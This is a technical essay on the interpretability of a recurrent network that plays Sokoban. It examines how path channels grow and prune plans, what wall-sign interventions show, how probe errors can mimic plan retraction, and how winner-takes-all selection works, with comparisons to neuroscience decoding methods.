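A network could use the extra time to try routes and reject them. To look for this, Taufeeque and colleagues compared the DRC with A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of partial solutions and always extends the one with the fewest total moves, counting those made so far and an estimate of those remaining. Each position it extends is called an expanded node, so A* expands many nodes on a level with many routes that look promising but fail. The number of expanded nodes did not correlate with the number of thinking steps the DRC needed, but levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer optimal solutions.

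That pattern fits a network that spends its time writing out a long plan better than one that works through many false starts, but the evidence is weak. A* estimated the remaining moves by adding up each box's distance to its nearest target, ignoring walls, and the levels where that estimate is misleading may be quite different from the levels that mislead the network. A* also doesn't backtrack in the depth-first sense. It can leave one partial solution on its list and turn to another, so the number of nodes it expands is not a count of retractions.

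To look for a value attached to each plan, the researchers trained probes to recover the DRC's own estimate of its future reward from the hidden state. Probes on a whole layer explained 97.7 to 99.7 per cent of the estimate's variation, and probes on single squares explained 41.0 to 79.2 per cent. The researchers inspected the single-square readings but found no pattern of values belonging to different plans. The whole-layer probes probably succeed by indirectly counting the squares that the agent will step on, because the number of steps almost determines the reward.

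These two negative results are the basis for the low-confidence finding that the DRC does not search. The failed probe is a limited test because its training labels were values of the current position and did not include the values of rejected routes.

### Growth and retraction

A decoded plan's F1 score can rise because the network added correct arrows or because it removed wrong ones, so a rise doesn't by itself show that the network retracted anything. Suppose the agent will push boxes off ten squares, and the decoded plan has four correct arrows and two wrong ones. Its F1, counting only arrows, is 50 per cent. If the network adds two correct arrows and keeps the wrong ones, F1 rises to 67 per cent. If it only removes the two wrong arrows, F1 rises to 57 per cent.

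Plan length has the same problem. An average growth of 2.03 squares per step could mean that the network adds 2.03 squares and removes none, or adds 7.03 and removes 5. Switching an arrow from left to right doesn't change the length. The published averages for thinking steps and pacing therefore don't show how much of a plan the network retracts.

A suitable count would compare the arrow on each square at one tick with the arrow on the same square at the next:

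- added: "never" becomes a direction;
- removed: a direction becomes "never";
- redirected: one direction becomes another;
- kept: the direction stays the same.

The change in plan length is the number of arrows added minus the number removed, so reporting all four numbers would distinguish growth from replacement. The count should use box arrows during forced thinking steps, when the board stays still and a completed push can't cause an arrow to disappear.

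Single arrows may flicker, so a candidate retraction should involve several neighbouring arrows at the end of a route. One could require that these arrows last at least three ticks and then disappear or change direction within a few ticks of each other, while the arrows before them on the route stay. New arrows should then continue from the last square that kept its arrow. The three-tick threshold is arbitrary, so it would be sensible to report results for several thresholds.

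The count also needs a comparison, such as between pairs of levels that differ in one wall, so that the network's first route is blocked in one level and open in the other. If arrows disappear equally often in both, the removals have little to do with failure. If they disappear mainly in the blocked level, the network is probably retracting routes that don't work, though the count would not show which signal causes the retraction. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) describe pruning at obstacles, which is a reason to expect more removals in the blocked level.

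## How does the Sokoban network drop a path that hits a wall?

The FAR.AI network uses the same weights to shorten a blocked path as it does to lengthen an open one. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced both processes through individual channels and weights in *Interpreting learned search*, an earlier version of their paper on path channels. They also intervened on a possible failure signal, which the steering experiments did not do.

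### Where the network stores a path

Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 of the network's output channels by hand and concluded that 59 of them carry parts of the plan. Of these, 20 represent pushing a box in one direction, 10 represent moving the agent in one direction, and 29 combine several directions. The other 37 hold the agent's next move, the positions of boxes and targets, or nothing the researchers could identify.

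A high activation on a square of a box-right channel means the agent will push a box right from that square. A route that goes right for three squares and then down appears as a row of three active squares in a box-right channel, followed by a column of active squares in a box-down channel. Some channels mark a planned move with a negative activation instead, but the mechanism is the same.

The network has short-term channels, which predict pushes over about the next ten steps, and long-term channels, which predict later ones. Suppose one box will soon move right from a square and another will later move down from the same square. Until the first box has passed, activation in the short-term right channel suppresses the short-term down channel, and only a long-term channel holds the downward push. Once it has passed, the downward push enters the short-term down channel and usually fades from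 the long-term one. A planned move can therefore disappear from one channel while remaining in the plan.

Editing these channels also changes what the agent does. When the researchers edited the box channels to cause a different move, they succeeded in 86.3 per cent of cases, against 82.5 per cent for edits that used the earlier box probe. They think the probes did worse because probes also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

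### How a path grows

The encoder, the network's first stage, processes the picture of the board, and its weights start short path segments at the boxes, the targets and the agent. The network then lengthens these segments with what Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels. A kernel is a small grid of weights that computes a square's new value from the old values of that square and its neighbours. The network applies the same kernel at every square.

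In a box-right channel, the forward kernel passes activation to the next square on the right, because a push to the right moves the box there. The backward kernel passes activation to the next square on the left, where the box must have come from. Segments can therefore grow forward from a box and backward from a target until they meet. The kernels encode how each push changes the box's position, which is part of a model of the game.

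Other kernels connect the channels for different directions and let a path turn. Their weights are much smaller, so a path tends to run straight until something stops it. Each application of a kernel carries activation only one square, but the network's several layers and duplicate channels let a path grow by several squares per move.

This description comes from averages over many kernels. In plots of the individual kernels that link box-down channels to one another, most did not have the ideal pattern. The averages may still describe the kernels' combined effect, because the network adds up their contributions.

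### How a path shrinks

Each module of the network computes its output *h* from its memory grid *c*:

*h* = *O* × tanh(*c*),

where tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, and *O* is the output gate. In this network, the output gate also ranges from −1 to 1, so it can turn a positive stored value into a negative output. In the box-right channel that Taufeeque and colleagues examined most closely, the output gate is strongly negative on wall squares.

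The plan extension kernels spread positive and negative values in the same way. A positive value at the end of a path lengthens the path, while a negative value spreads back along it and weakens it.

The forget gate seems to contribute little to erasing a plan, although it is the obvious candidate. Replacing its values with their average at the first tick of every step reduced performance by only 2.66 per cent. Doing the same to the output gate left the network unable to solve any level.

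A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how a path can weaken, starting at its blocked end. Four squares lie in a row between a target fixed at 1 and a wall fixed at −1. Each square starts at 1, and at each tick it takes the average of its two neighbours' previous values.

| Tick | Target | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
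| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −1 |
| After many ticks | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −1 |

The path weakens first beside the wall and last beside the target. Unlike depth-first search, the toy rule ignores exits, and the erosion stops where the target's influence balances the wall's. Taufeeque and colleagues similarly describe a path's value in the real network as the result of an equilibrium. Erosion in the real network does not have to stop exactly at a junction, because the directions there compete and a weakened direction can lose to its rival.

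Negative contributions also remove moves that the agent has already made. When the agent or a box arrives on a new square, the encoder weights that detect it add a contribution opposite in sign to the plan, which deletes the completed move.

### The backtrack level

Taufeeque and colleagues show the network pruning a blocked path on a 20-by-20 level that they call the backtrack level. This level has four times the area of the training boards, and the network's final stage, which turns the hidden state into a move, accepts only the original board size. The researchers therefore replace that stage with a small probe that predicts the next move with 77.9 per cent accuracy, a method Taufeeque and colleagues introduced in 2024. They leave the layers that build the plan unchanged.

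One path segment grows forward from the box and another grows backward from the target. The dead end is on the backward segment. This segment grows opposite to the direction of the pushes, so it consists of downward pushes where it grows upward and rightward pushes where it grows left.

1. The segment reaches a junction, D1, where it can continue upward in the box-down channels or turn left in the box-right channels. The kernels for going straight are stronger, so the upward continuation dominates.
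2. At D2 the segment meets a wall and turns into the box-right channel. It continues until it meets another wall at D3.
3. The output gate makes the box-right activation at D3 strongly negative. The forward kernel, which carries activation to the right, takes this negative value back from D3 towards D2.
4. The box-down activation at D1 weakens. The box-right activation at D1 can then grow, and the segment continues along the other exit.
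5. The new route meets the segment from the box and completes a correct path.

In the example maze, D1 corresponds to the junction at square 6 and D3 to the end of the left branch. The published pictures show the collision at D3 at tick 16, counting from 0, and the correct path at tick 28. So the change of route took at most twelve ticks, which is as much computation as the network does for four moves.

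The network built the stretch from D2 to D3 onto the upward path from D1, so what it computed next depended on the upward path. That satisfies part of the commitment condition. However, the segment had not yet reached the box, so it probably influenced the agent's moves little.

The retraction is harder to check. Taufeeque and colleagues report that the box-down activation at D1 weakens, but their pictures from tick 16 onward show only the box-right channel. A reader therefore can't see the weakening, or whether the downward pushes between D1 and the target stayed active throughout. Those pushes should stay active in a backtrack but not in a restart.

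The new route starts from D1, as the definition requires. A weak activation for the turn was already present when the path continued upward instead, and it isn't clear from the pictures how much of the new route existed before the collision.

### Making the wall positive

To test whether the negative activation causes the retreat, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the values on the wall squares near D3 with their absolute values. The edited network kept the blocked path and continued it through the wall. At tick 28, it still had a route through the wall, while the unedited network had a correct route.

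In the conference slides *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues summarise the result by saying the edit "makes the agent ignore the wall". The pictures support this for the planned route, but they don't show how the agent moved.

The researchers then applied the same edit on 512 levels, at moments when a plan square next to a negative square lost more than half its activation in one step. They counted the edit as a success if the plan square no longer weakened. The edit succeeded in 85.1 ± 5.0 per cent of cases in long-term channels and 48.9 ± 3.3 per cent in short-term channels (95 per cent confidence intervals). The box-right channel in the backtrack level is long-term, so the worked example comes from the group with the higher success rate.

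Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the gap to the different roles of the two kinds of channel. Long-term channels hold plans for later, and negative activations in them mostly prune paths. In short-term channels, negative activations also help the network choose between directions and avoid pushes that would make the level unsolvable. The researchers expect filtering out those cases to raise the short-term figure.

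This is plausible, but they did not do the filtering. Completed moves could also contribute to the gap, because short-term channels hold the pushes the agent is about to make. If the encoder weakens a plan square because the agent has just made that push, changing the sign of a neighbouring square need not prevent the weakening.

Changing a negative value to a positive one removes the negative value and also adds a positive one. In the toy calculation, square 4 falls from 1 to 0 at the first tick. If the wall stayed at 0 instead of −1, square 4 would fall to 0.5, and if the wall stayed at 1, square 4 would not fall at all. Part of the effect therefore comes from the added positive value, which the kernels would pass to the adjacent square regardless of why that square had weakened. A useful control would add positive values of the same size beside plan squares that weaken for some other reason.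 If those squares recovered just as often, the 85.1 per cent would be weak evidence that negative activation causes retraction.

One defence of the edit is that the dependence condition requires a comparison with an open branch. On an open branch, the path would have continued onto the next square and made its value positive, so the edit gives the square the right sign. But the edit takes the value's size from the wall, and a path that continued normally might have produced a much smaller value.

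The outcome on the 512 levels also covers only one adjacent square over one step. In the toy calculation, a success would mean only that square 4 stayed at 1 at the first tick. The rest of the path could still disappear later, and the alternative route could take over. The researchers do not report whether the edit changed the final plan, the agent's moves or the number of levels solved. Only the backtrack level, a single example, connects the edit to the whole route.

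### The wall or the failed plan?

The edit may have stopped the network from detecting the wall, leaving no failure for it to respond to. The negative values at D3 normally stop the path from growing into the wall and also remove part of the existing path. After the edit, the path went straight through the wall, as it would if the network had never detected it. A cleaner edit would block only the removal and leave the wall as a barrier, so that the old path stayed in place and ended at D3.

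The best reply is that the network kept most of its information about the wall. The researchers changed only values near D3 in a path channel, and the network still received the whole board at every tick. Their list of channels also includes others that respond to walls, some only weakly. The network lost a negative value for one move, a push to the right at D3, and a value of that kind already evaluates a possible action.

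Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path channels to a value function, which estimates how much reward an action will lead to. The comparison is loose because the path channels do not give longer paths lower values, even though longer paths earn less reward. The network tends to choose short paths because they connect sooner.

The distinction between a wall and a failed plan may also not apply here. The depth-first program in the example maze does not evaluate the left branch separately; it only finds that L3 has no unvisited neighbour. If the Sokoban network stores a plan and its evaluation in the same numbers, a plan's failure may be nothing more than a negative value at the end of its path.

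This reply seems mostly right, but the distinction still affects which squares an experimenter should edit. The negative value at D3 may be there whether or not a path reaches it, in which case it describes the board. A negative value on the floor between D3 and D2 is better evidence of failure if it appears only when a path has run into the wall. An experimenter could leave D3 negative and hold those floor squares at the values they had before the collision. If the upward path at D1 then survived, the network would have kept the plan while still representing the obstacle that blocks it. Taufeeque and colleagues do not report such a test.

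The experimenter would also have to check that negative values do not spread from walls even when there is no path, because another network solves mazes that way. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post about work at FAR.AI in February 2023, describes a recurrent network trained on 9-by-9 mazes with the correct route marked. Its output over 40 iterations on a 33-by-33 maze suggests that it marks dead ends as negative and the start and goal as positive, and spreads both kinds of value through the corridors.

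In the example maze, such a network would mark L3 as negative and spread that value to L2 and L1. At the junction it would wait until only one corridor remained undecided. By then the values from the left branch would be negative and those from the corridor or the goal positive, and the positive values would override the negative ones. The network would never have adopted the left branch, so it would have nothing to retract. The post supports this reading with pictures of the output but no interventions. The possibility still matters here because negative activation would spread back from a dead end whether or not the network had first adopted the path. In the backtrack level, a positive path did occupy the squares first.

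### Other networks and larger boards

Taufeeque and colleagues also examined four more networks that they had trained from different random starts. They found similar path channels, plan extension kernels and competition between directions, but did not repeat the wall edit on either the backtrack level or the wider set of levels. The similar kernels make similar pruning likely, since any kernel that extends a path can also carry a negative value along it. But pruning also requires strongly negative values at obstacles, and the comparison of the five networks did not test the effect of those values. All five networks had the same architecture and played the same game.

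The researchers report that even in the original network, a slight change in an obstacle's shape or the agent's position can switch the chosen plan for no apparent reason. A comparison of levels that differ in one wall would therefore need many pairs, because a single change of plan might have nothing to do with a blocked path.

Distance limits the mechanism too. On a 40-by-40 version of the backtrack level, the original network fails because its path fades and can't extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. The same kernels carry negative values, so those may fade over a similar distance. If they do, a wall far from a junction could not reverse the choice made there.

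The researchers tried to extend the network's range by multiplying the weights that carry the hidden state between layers and from one tick to the next. With a factor of 1.2, the network solved a 16-by-16 zigzag level it had previously failed and similar levels up to 25 by 25. Their accounts of larger boards do not fully agree. With a factor of 1.4, the network's plan got stuck in a loop on a 40-by-40 board, yet in one caption they credit stronger weights with solving the backtrack level at that size.

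When the plan gets stuck, the stronger weights may have upset the balance between growth and pruning. They amplify the positive values of a path as well as the negative values from a wall, so a ring of positive squares could keep itself active with no target to support it. Taufeeque and colleagues did not test this explanation. Depth-first search does not depend on such a balance, because it deletes the last square from its list the same way in a maze of any size.

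## Could the decoded change of plan be an error of the probe?

Taufeeque and colleagues read the backtrack level directly from path channels, but most published pictures of a changing Sokoban plan come from a trained probe. Every probe decodes some squares incorrectly, and an error that appears and then disappears looks like a change of plan.

### How often chance produces a false retraction

Suppose a network holds the same ten-square plan for the 15 ticks of a five-step pause, and a probe misreads each square at each tick with a probability of 5 per cent. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 150 readings are correct is

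0.95¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.0005.

The decoded plan therefore shows at least one false change in 99.95 per cent of such pauses. On average, seven or eight readings per pause are wrong.

Most of these errors last only one tick, so a rule that ignores brief changes removes nearly all of them. The chance that one square is wrong at three given successive ticks is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. A run of three can start at 13 of the 15 ticks and on any of the ten squares, so the chance of at least one such run in a level is at most 130 in 8,000, or 1.6 per cent (the exact figure is 1.5 per cent). That is still about 15 false cases in 1,000 levels, enough to fill a page of examples. If a false case requires three neighbouring squares to be wrong at the same three ticks, its chance at any given place and time falls to about 2 in a trillion.

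These reassuring figures assume that errors at successive ticks are independent, which is unrealistic. A recurrent network carries much of its hidden state from one tick to the next, and the probe applies the same weights each time, so the cause of an error will often still be there a tick later. For example, the overall error rate could stay at 5 per cent while a wrong reading had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another on the same square.

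| Chance of a false change in a ten-square plan over 15 ticks | Lasting at least three ticks | Lasting at least five ticks |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 1.5% | 0.003% |
| Errors with an 80% chance of persisting | 68% | 47% |

A stricter threshold helps much less in the second row. If a probe misreads a whole branch for the first five ticks of every game, the error will pass a five-tick rule every time. A persistence rule is therefore useful only if researchers have measured how long the probe's errors last. Errors may also cluster in space, because the network's kernels pass activation between neighbouring squares.

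The 5 per cent is a round number. For the one-square probe that reads box pushes from layer 2, Bush and colleagues report recall of 91 to 93 per cent for the four directions, so it gets 7 to 9 per cent of the squares on real routes wrong. The layer 1 probe gets 11 to 20 per cent wrong. On squares that no box will leave again, the layer 2 probe shows a false arrow only 0.6 per cent of the time. The error rate is therefore much higher on real routes than off them, and a missing arrow on a route looks like a retraction. Some of these errors may come from the network rather than the probe, because the network may not yet have planned the push.

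### Readings outside the training conditions

Bush and colleagues trained their probes on the state after the third and last tick of each move. Their curve for the 15-tick pause also uses the states after the first and second ticks, so ten of its 15 points come from a kind of state the probes were not trained on. The same is true of four of the six ticks in the plugged-corridor level and the contested-target level. Their other examples rely less on such states, since three of the five evaluative ones and three of the five adaptive ones use only the state after the last tick of each step.

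Even there, the first two steps of each level made up less than 6 per cent of the training data, because the data averaged 36 positions per level.

The mismatch is wider in the 2024 work by Taufeeque and colleagues. They left out the first five steps of every episode when collecting probe data, because the plan is still forming then. Their box probe's score of 86.4 per cent therefore applies only to the later part of the game, but they also used the probe on thinking steps at the start of a level and on early pacing. Probe error may account for part of the low F1 at the start of a pacing loop. Comparing those steps with others at the same point in the game helps only if the probe is equally inaccurate on both.

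Neuroscientists face a similar difficulty with brains. Stokes, Kusunoki and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic Coding for Cognitive Control in Prefrontal Cortex*, found that an instruction cue sends activity in the primate prefrontal cortex through a rapid series of states before it settles. A decoder trained on the settled state could misread the earlier ones, even if the animal followed the same instruction throughout. The same problem can arise in the Sokoban network, because a planned push can pass from a long-term path channel to a short-term one. A probe that relies mainly on the long-term channel would then show the push fading even though it is still planned.

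### An abandoned plan has no label

Training the probe on every tick can penalize correct readings, because the training labels come from what the agent eventually does. If the network plans to go left at ticks 1 to 3, changes to right at tick 4, and the agent then goes right, the label for the junction is "right" at every tick, so a probe that correctly reads "left" at tick 2 gets a lower score.

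Training on early ticks would push the probe away from such readings. It would learn to use anything in the early activations that predicts the final route, including information about walls that the network had not yet applied to its plan. The probe could then output "right" from the start and hide a real backtrack. The F1 at early ticks, whether high or low, therefore does not establish how well the probe reads early plans.

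It is hard to say whether the mistakes in decoded plans are errors of the probe or, as Bush and colleagues suggest, plans that the agent considered. Bush and colleagues report that paths for the agent contain far more mistakes than routes for boxes, and that the mistakes in the agent's paths are usually a few wrong arrows in a path with the right overall shape. Scattered wrong arrows look more like probe noise than a rejected plan. A complete route from a box through a plugged corridor to a target is harder to attribute to noise. The one-square probe computes each arrow separately and can't join up a route by itself, so something in the activations must line up along the corridor.

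An experimenter can get the missing label from behaviour by cutting the computation short. Bush and colleagues have such evidence from their levels with a 14-square corridor, although they present it as evidence of search. In the five levels they illustrate, the plan decoded after the third tick still contains the push that seals the corridor. Without thinking steps, the agent has to act on its state at that point, and it makes this push and fails all five levels. After five thinking steps, the decoded plan no longer contains the push, and the agent solves all five. The early plan therefore described well what the agent would have done at the time.

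This seems to be the best evidence in the Sokoban work that the network did contain a decoded plan that later vanished. It also comes from states after the last tick of a step, as in the probe's training data. However, it confirms only the next move or two, because the agent keeps computing once it starts moving and may revise the rest of the route. A fuller test would end the pause after one thinking step, then two, and so on, in many levels, and compare the start of the decoded plan with the agent's next moves each time.

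### Information the network may not use

A probe can also read a quantity correctly when the network makes little use of it. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues measured this by editing the hidden state through their probes. If *h* is the list of activations and *p* the probe's weights for the chosen answer, the edited state is

*h*′ = *h* + (*p* / |*p*|²) × max(0, *α* − *p*·*h*).

The intervention is the smallest change that raises the probe's score for a given answer to at least *α*. For the two direction probes, the researchers also set the scores of the other answers to zero. They then counted how often the agent's action changed to match the given answer. They also tested a probe for the box the agent will move next and one for the next target.

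| Quantity | F1 of the probe | Causal effect, average | Causal effect, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The agent's direction is fairly easy to decode, but editing it seldom changes what the agent does. The probe for the next box predicts slightly better than the probe for direction, yet editing with it has slightly less effect, so a probe's accuracy is evidently a poor guide to whether the agent uses the decoded information.

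A weak effect may be the fault of the edit, so it doesn't prove that the network ignores the information. The researchers changed only the current square of the box, target or agent, and suggest that contradictory information on other squares may have caused some of the failures. Bush and colleagues had far more success with edits to the agent's path, but they suppressed several squares at once. They suspect that the agent plans mainly around boxes and adds its own movements where needed. If so, the network could quickly recompute an edited step from the unedited box routes. Either way, an arrow that vanishes from the agent's path is weaker evidence of a dropped plan than one that vanishes from a box's route.

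The same gap exists in language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through a grid described in text. Probes recovered a rough map and upcoming moves from single layers, at fixed marker tokens before and after the model's written reasoning. Replacing the activations at such tokens in a single layer had no effect on the model's choice of action. The researchers could change that choice only by replacing activations in all layers at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or at the last token before the action.

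### What changes when the channels are read directly

Reading a path channel requires no training labels, so no fitted classifier can fail at unfamiliar ticks. If the activation at a square falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the hidden state has certainly changed there, but the change may not mean that the network dropped the move.

The researchers still had to decide what each channel stands for. Reading the channels also requires a threshold above which an activation counts as a planned move. If a value hovers near that threshold, the decoded move will flicker on and off, as it would with a noisy probe. Because a planned push can move between channels, the safest reading would add up all the long-term and short-term channels for a direction and report the values alongside the arrows.

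### How neuroscientists check a decoded change of mind

Researchers who record from animals have lacked this label for longer, since nobody can observe a choice that an animal considered and then dropped. One solution is to train the decoder on trials with only one viable option, where there is nothing to reconsider. In *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex*, two monkeys sometimes had only one viable target and sometimes a free choice. A decoder trained on the forced choices was highly reliable on the free ones. Most free choices looked quick and steady, but in some the neural activity first matched one choice and then the other, and in others no clear plan formed for a while. This neural indecision accompanied indecision in the animals' behaviour, which was measured without the decoder.

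The Sokoban counterpart would be to train a probe on levels where each box has only one possible route, then apply it to levels with a tempting dead end. On the training levels, any complete early plan should match the final one, so the labels would be right at early ticks too. Single-route levels may be easier than ordinary ones, though, and the network may represent them differently.

Another precaution is to require the decoded change to be strong as well as lasting. *Neural population dynamics underlying evidence accumulation in multiple rat brain regions* used neural activity to estimate which way a rat was leaning as it listened to clicks. It counted a change of mind only if the estimate stayed on one side of the decision threshold for at least 50 milliseconds, then on the other side for at least 50, and exceeded an absolute value of 2 within that window. A similar margin would reject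 the invented unstable probe from the comparison of rival explanations, where the two directions never differed by more than 0.09, but it would not reject a probe that gives wrong answers with high confidence.

In the same study, changes of mind were common in the anterior dorsal striatum but rare in the frontal orienting fields, a region of the rat's frontal cortex. Bush and colleagues similarly note that some otherwise correct plans contain mistakes that appear in only one layer of the network. They suggest that the agent is trying variations, but an error in that layer's probe would look the same.

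Knowing in advance when a change of mind should happen also helps. *Stable choice coding in rat frontal orienting fields* describes rats that tracked a changing hidden state and so often had to reverse a provisional decision. The researchers used a model to predict when these reversals would happen and examined neural activity around those times. For the Sokoban network, corridor length could be used to predict when the plan changes. The decoded push at the mouth should vanish later in levels with longer corridors, at about the pause length where the agent stops making the push.

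### Controls for a decoded retraction

Agreement between probes is useful only if they could fail separately. If two probes are each wrong on 5 per cent of readings, both will be wrong on 0.25 per cent if their errors are independent, but on 5 per cent if they always fail together. Bush and colleagues trained each probe from five random starts, and the F1 scores of their one-square probes varied by less than 0.001. That is reassuring about the training procedure, but the five share their data, labels and layer, so a systematic error would appear in all of them. Comparing probes trained on different levels and layers, or a probe with a set of path channels, would be more informative.

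A large decoder brings a further risk, because it may compute the plan itself from information about the board. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks as a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). The experimenter replaces the real labels with random ones and trains the same kind of probe again. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sets out,

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

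If selectivity is low, the probe may be accurate because of its own capacity. This is a minor concern with Bush and colleagues' one-square probes, which have 160 weights and are fitted to almost seven million labelled squares.

The control has a weakness too, because a probe can look up a word's random label if the activations identify the word. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), researchers gave each distinct word a random part of speech, and their probe still scored 74.48 per cent, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. That gap made it their least selective probe, although their other tests suggested the opposite. They questioned the assumption that random labels can have no basis in the activations.

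For plans that change over time, the more relevant danger is that the probe recognises the tick rather than the plan. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language models, where probes predicted which hidden states from a chain of written reasoning would succeed when patched in. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position in the chain. One control gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among the states at each position. On a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking, probes scored on average 0.284 and 0.263 higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones in the two models tested.

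In Sokoban, the experimenter would shuffle the labels among levels at the same tick and square. A probe that beats this control at tick 2 distinguishes levels from one another at that tick. A probe that doesn't may just be producing "left" early and "right" late, whatever the level. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give a simple example of testing across time in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), where they trained decoders on the first 75 per cent of each of a foraging agent's episodes and tested them on the rest. A Sokoban study could report F1 and calibration separately for every tick. Calibration means that readings given with 90 per cent confidence are right 90 per cent of the time. It would be fairest to measure this on the single-route levels.

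An untrained network gives another baseline. Even random weights mix information from neighbouring squares, so a one-square probe on an untrained network can use more information than one on the raw board. Bush and colleagues retrained their probes on versions of the agent saved every million steps during early training, and F1 rose as the agent learned. But the labels depend on the agent's behaviour, which changed at the same time. For a cleaner comparison, the experimenter would show the untrained network the trained agent's games and use the trained agent's labels. Any apparent changes of plan the probe then finds can't be backtracks.

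Arghal and colleagues tried to stop the decoder from constructing a plan itself by having it predict ten moves at once from three tokens' activations. A decoder that produced one move at a time could use its first guesses to make the later ones fit, and so turn weak information into a coherent route. The best decoder, which had two layers, predicted the first move correctly in 66.49 per cent of cases from activations after the model's written reasoning and 41.5 per cent from activations before it. The best result for predicting all of the first five moves correctly was 7.3 per cent, from activations before the reasoning. Random guessing would give 0.1 per cent, but this is easy to beat because real paths often continue in a straight line.

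They also argue that a decoder that solved the navigation task itself should improve with size, but the four-layer version did no better overall than the two-layer one. However, larger decoders can also do worse because they overfit, which is a real possibility with 3,000 training trajectories. One-shot decoding removes one way of producing a plan that isn't in the activations, but a decoder could still compute a route from the map that they contain.

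Comparing blocked levels with matched open ones may be the most useful control, because the apparent retractions on open levels already include persistent and clustered probe errors, so we don't need to model those errors separately. Suppose the end of a route disappears from the decoded plan in 300 of 1,000 blocked levels and in 60 of 1,000 open ones. If the probe is equally reliable on both, its errors can explain at most about 60 of the 300.

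The estimate may count some real changes of plan as probe errors, because the network may sometimes change its plan on open levels too, as the FAR.AI agent did when it had two equally good paths. It may also miss some probe errors. A dead end may put the hidden state into unusual configurations that the probe reads badly, and these errors would not appear on open levels. Stopping the computation early would help to detect them. If the agent has to act at once and follows the decoded route into the dead end, that route was probably not a probe error.

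## Could both plans have been present from the start?

A picture with one arrow per square can't show a second-best plan. In the invented data for the rival explanations, the network with parallel candidates gives "left" 0.50 and "right" 0.46 at tick 3, then 0.46 and 0.51 at tick 4. Neither number changes by more than 0.05, yet the arrow flips from "left" to "right". Anyone who saw only the arrows would report that the network had dropped one plan for another.

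Showing the confidences as well is better, but they can mislead in a different way. A logistic probe, the usual kind, turns its scores into confidences that add up to 1:

confidence in answer *k* = exp(score of *k*) / sum of exp(score) over all answers.

If the score for "right" rises while the score for "left" stays the same, confidence in "left" falls. The invented scores below leave out "up" and "down".

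| State of the network | Scores: left, right, never | Confidence: left, right, never |
|---|---|---|
| Left-hand plan only | 3, 0, 0 | 90.9%, 4.5%, 4.5% |
| Right-hand plan grows, left-hand plan stays | 3, 6, 0 | 4.7%, 95.0%, 0.2% |
| Left-hand plan removed, right-hand plan built | 0, 3, 0 | 4.5%, 90.9%, 4.5% |

In the last two rows, confidence in "left" has fallen to about 5 per cent, although in one of them the network represents the left-hand plan as strongly as before. The rows differ in the ratio of "left" to "never", which is about 20 to 1 when the plan stays and 1 to 1 when it has gone. Path channels make this comparison easier because each direction has its own activations, which don't have to sum to a fixed total.

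### Two equal routes in the Sokoban network

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign of simultaneous plans in the DRC. But their box probe outputs only one direction per square, and its training data left out the start of each episode, so it was poorly suited to detecting two plans that competed briefly at that point.

Taufeeque and colleagues found such a contest in 2025 by reading the path channels directly. They built a level where a box has two equally good routes to its target, down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes are visible by the second tick, and the box-down and box-right channels have similar activations on the box's square. The plan extension kernels lengthen both routes. Four ticks later, near the end of the second move's computation, the network has selected one direction for the box.

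The researchers call the selection mechanism winner-takes-all. Among the short-term box channels, activation for one direction at a square reinforces itself and reduces activation for the other directions at that square, so a small lead grows. If the two routes start exactly equal, unequal weights break the tie because the box-down channels reinforce themselves more strongly than the box-right channels do.

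A toy model with invented numbers shows how this works. Let *d* be the strength of "down" on the box's square and *r* the strength of "right", both limited to the range from 0 to 1. At each tick,

*d*(new) = 1.5*d* − 0.5*r* and *r*(new) = 1.5*r* − 0.5*d*.

The sum of the two values stays constant and their difference keeps doubling until one of them reaches a limit. The middle column of the table leaves out the two negative terms. In the last column, the right-hand route gets an extra 0.2 at tick 1, as it might if a segment growing back from the target had just reached it.

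| Tick | *d* / *r* with inhibition | *d* / *r* without inhibition | *d* / *r* with inhibition and late support for "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 / 0.48 | 0.52 / 0.48 | 0.52 / 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.54 / 0.46 | 0.78 / 0.72 | 0.54 / 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 1 / 1 | 0.48 / 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.66 / 0.34 | 1 / 1 | 0.36 / 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.82 / 0.18 | 1 / 1 | 0.12 / 1 |
| 5 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 |

In this model, inhibition only enlarges an existing lead, so reversing the order of the two routes requires something else to change the balance. The last column shows a reversal even though nothing in it has failed. The support also has to come early. If "right" gains 0.2 at tick 5, when "down" is at full strength, "right" is back at 0 one tick later.

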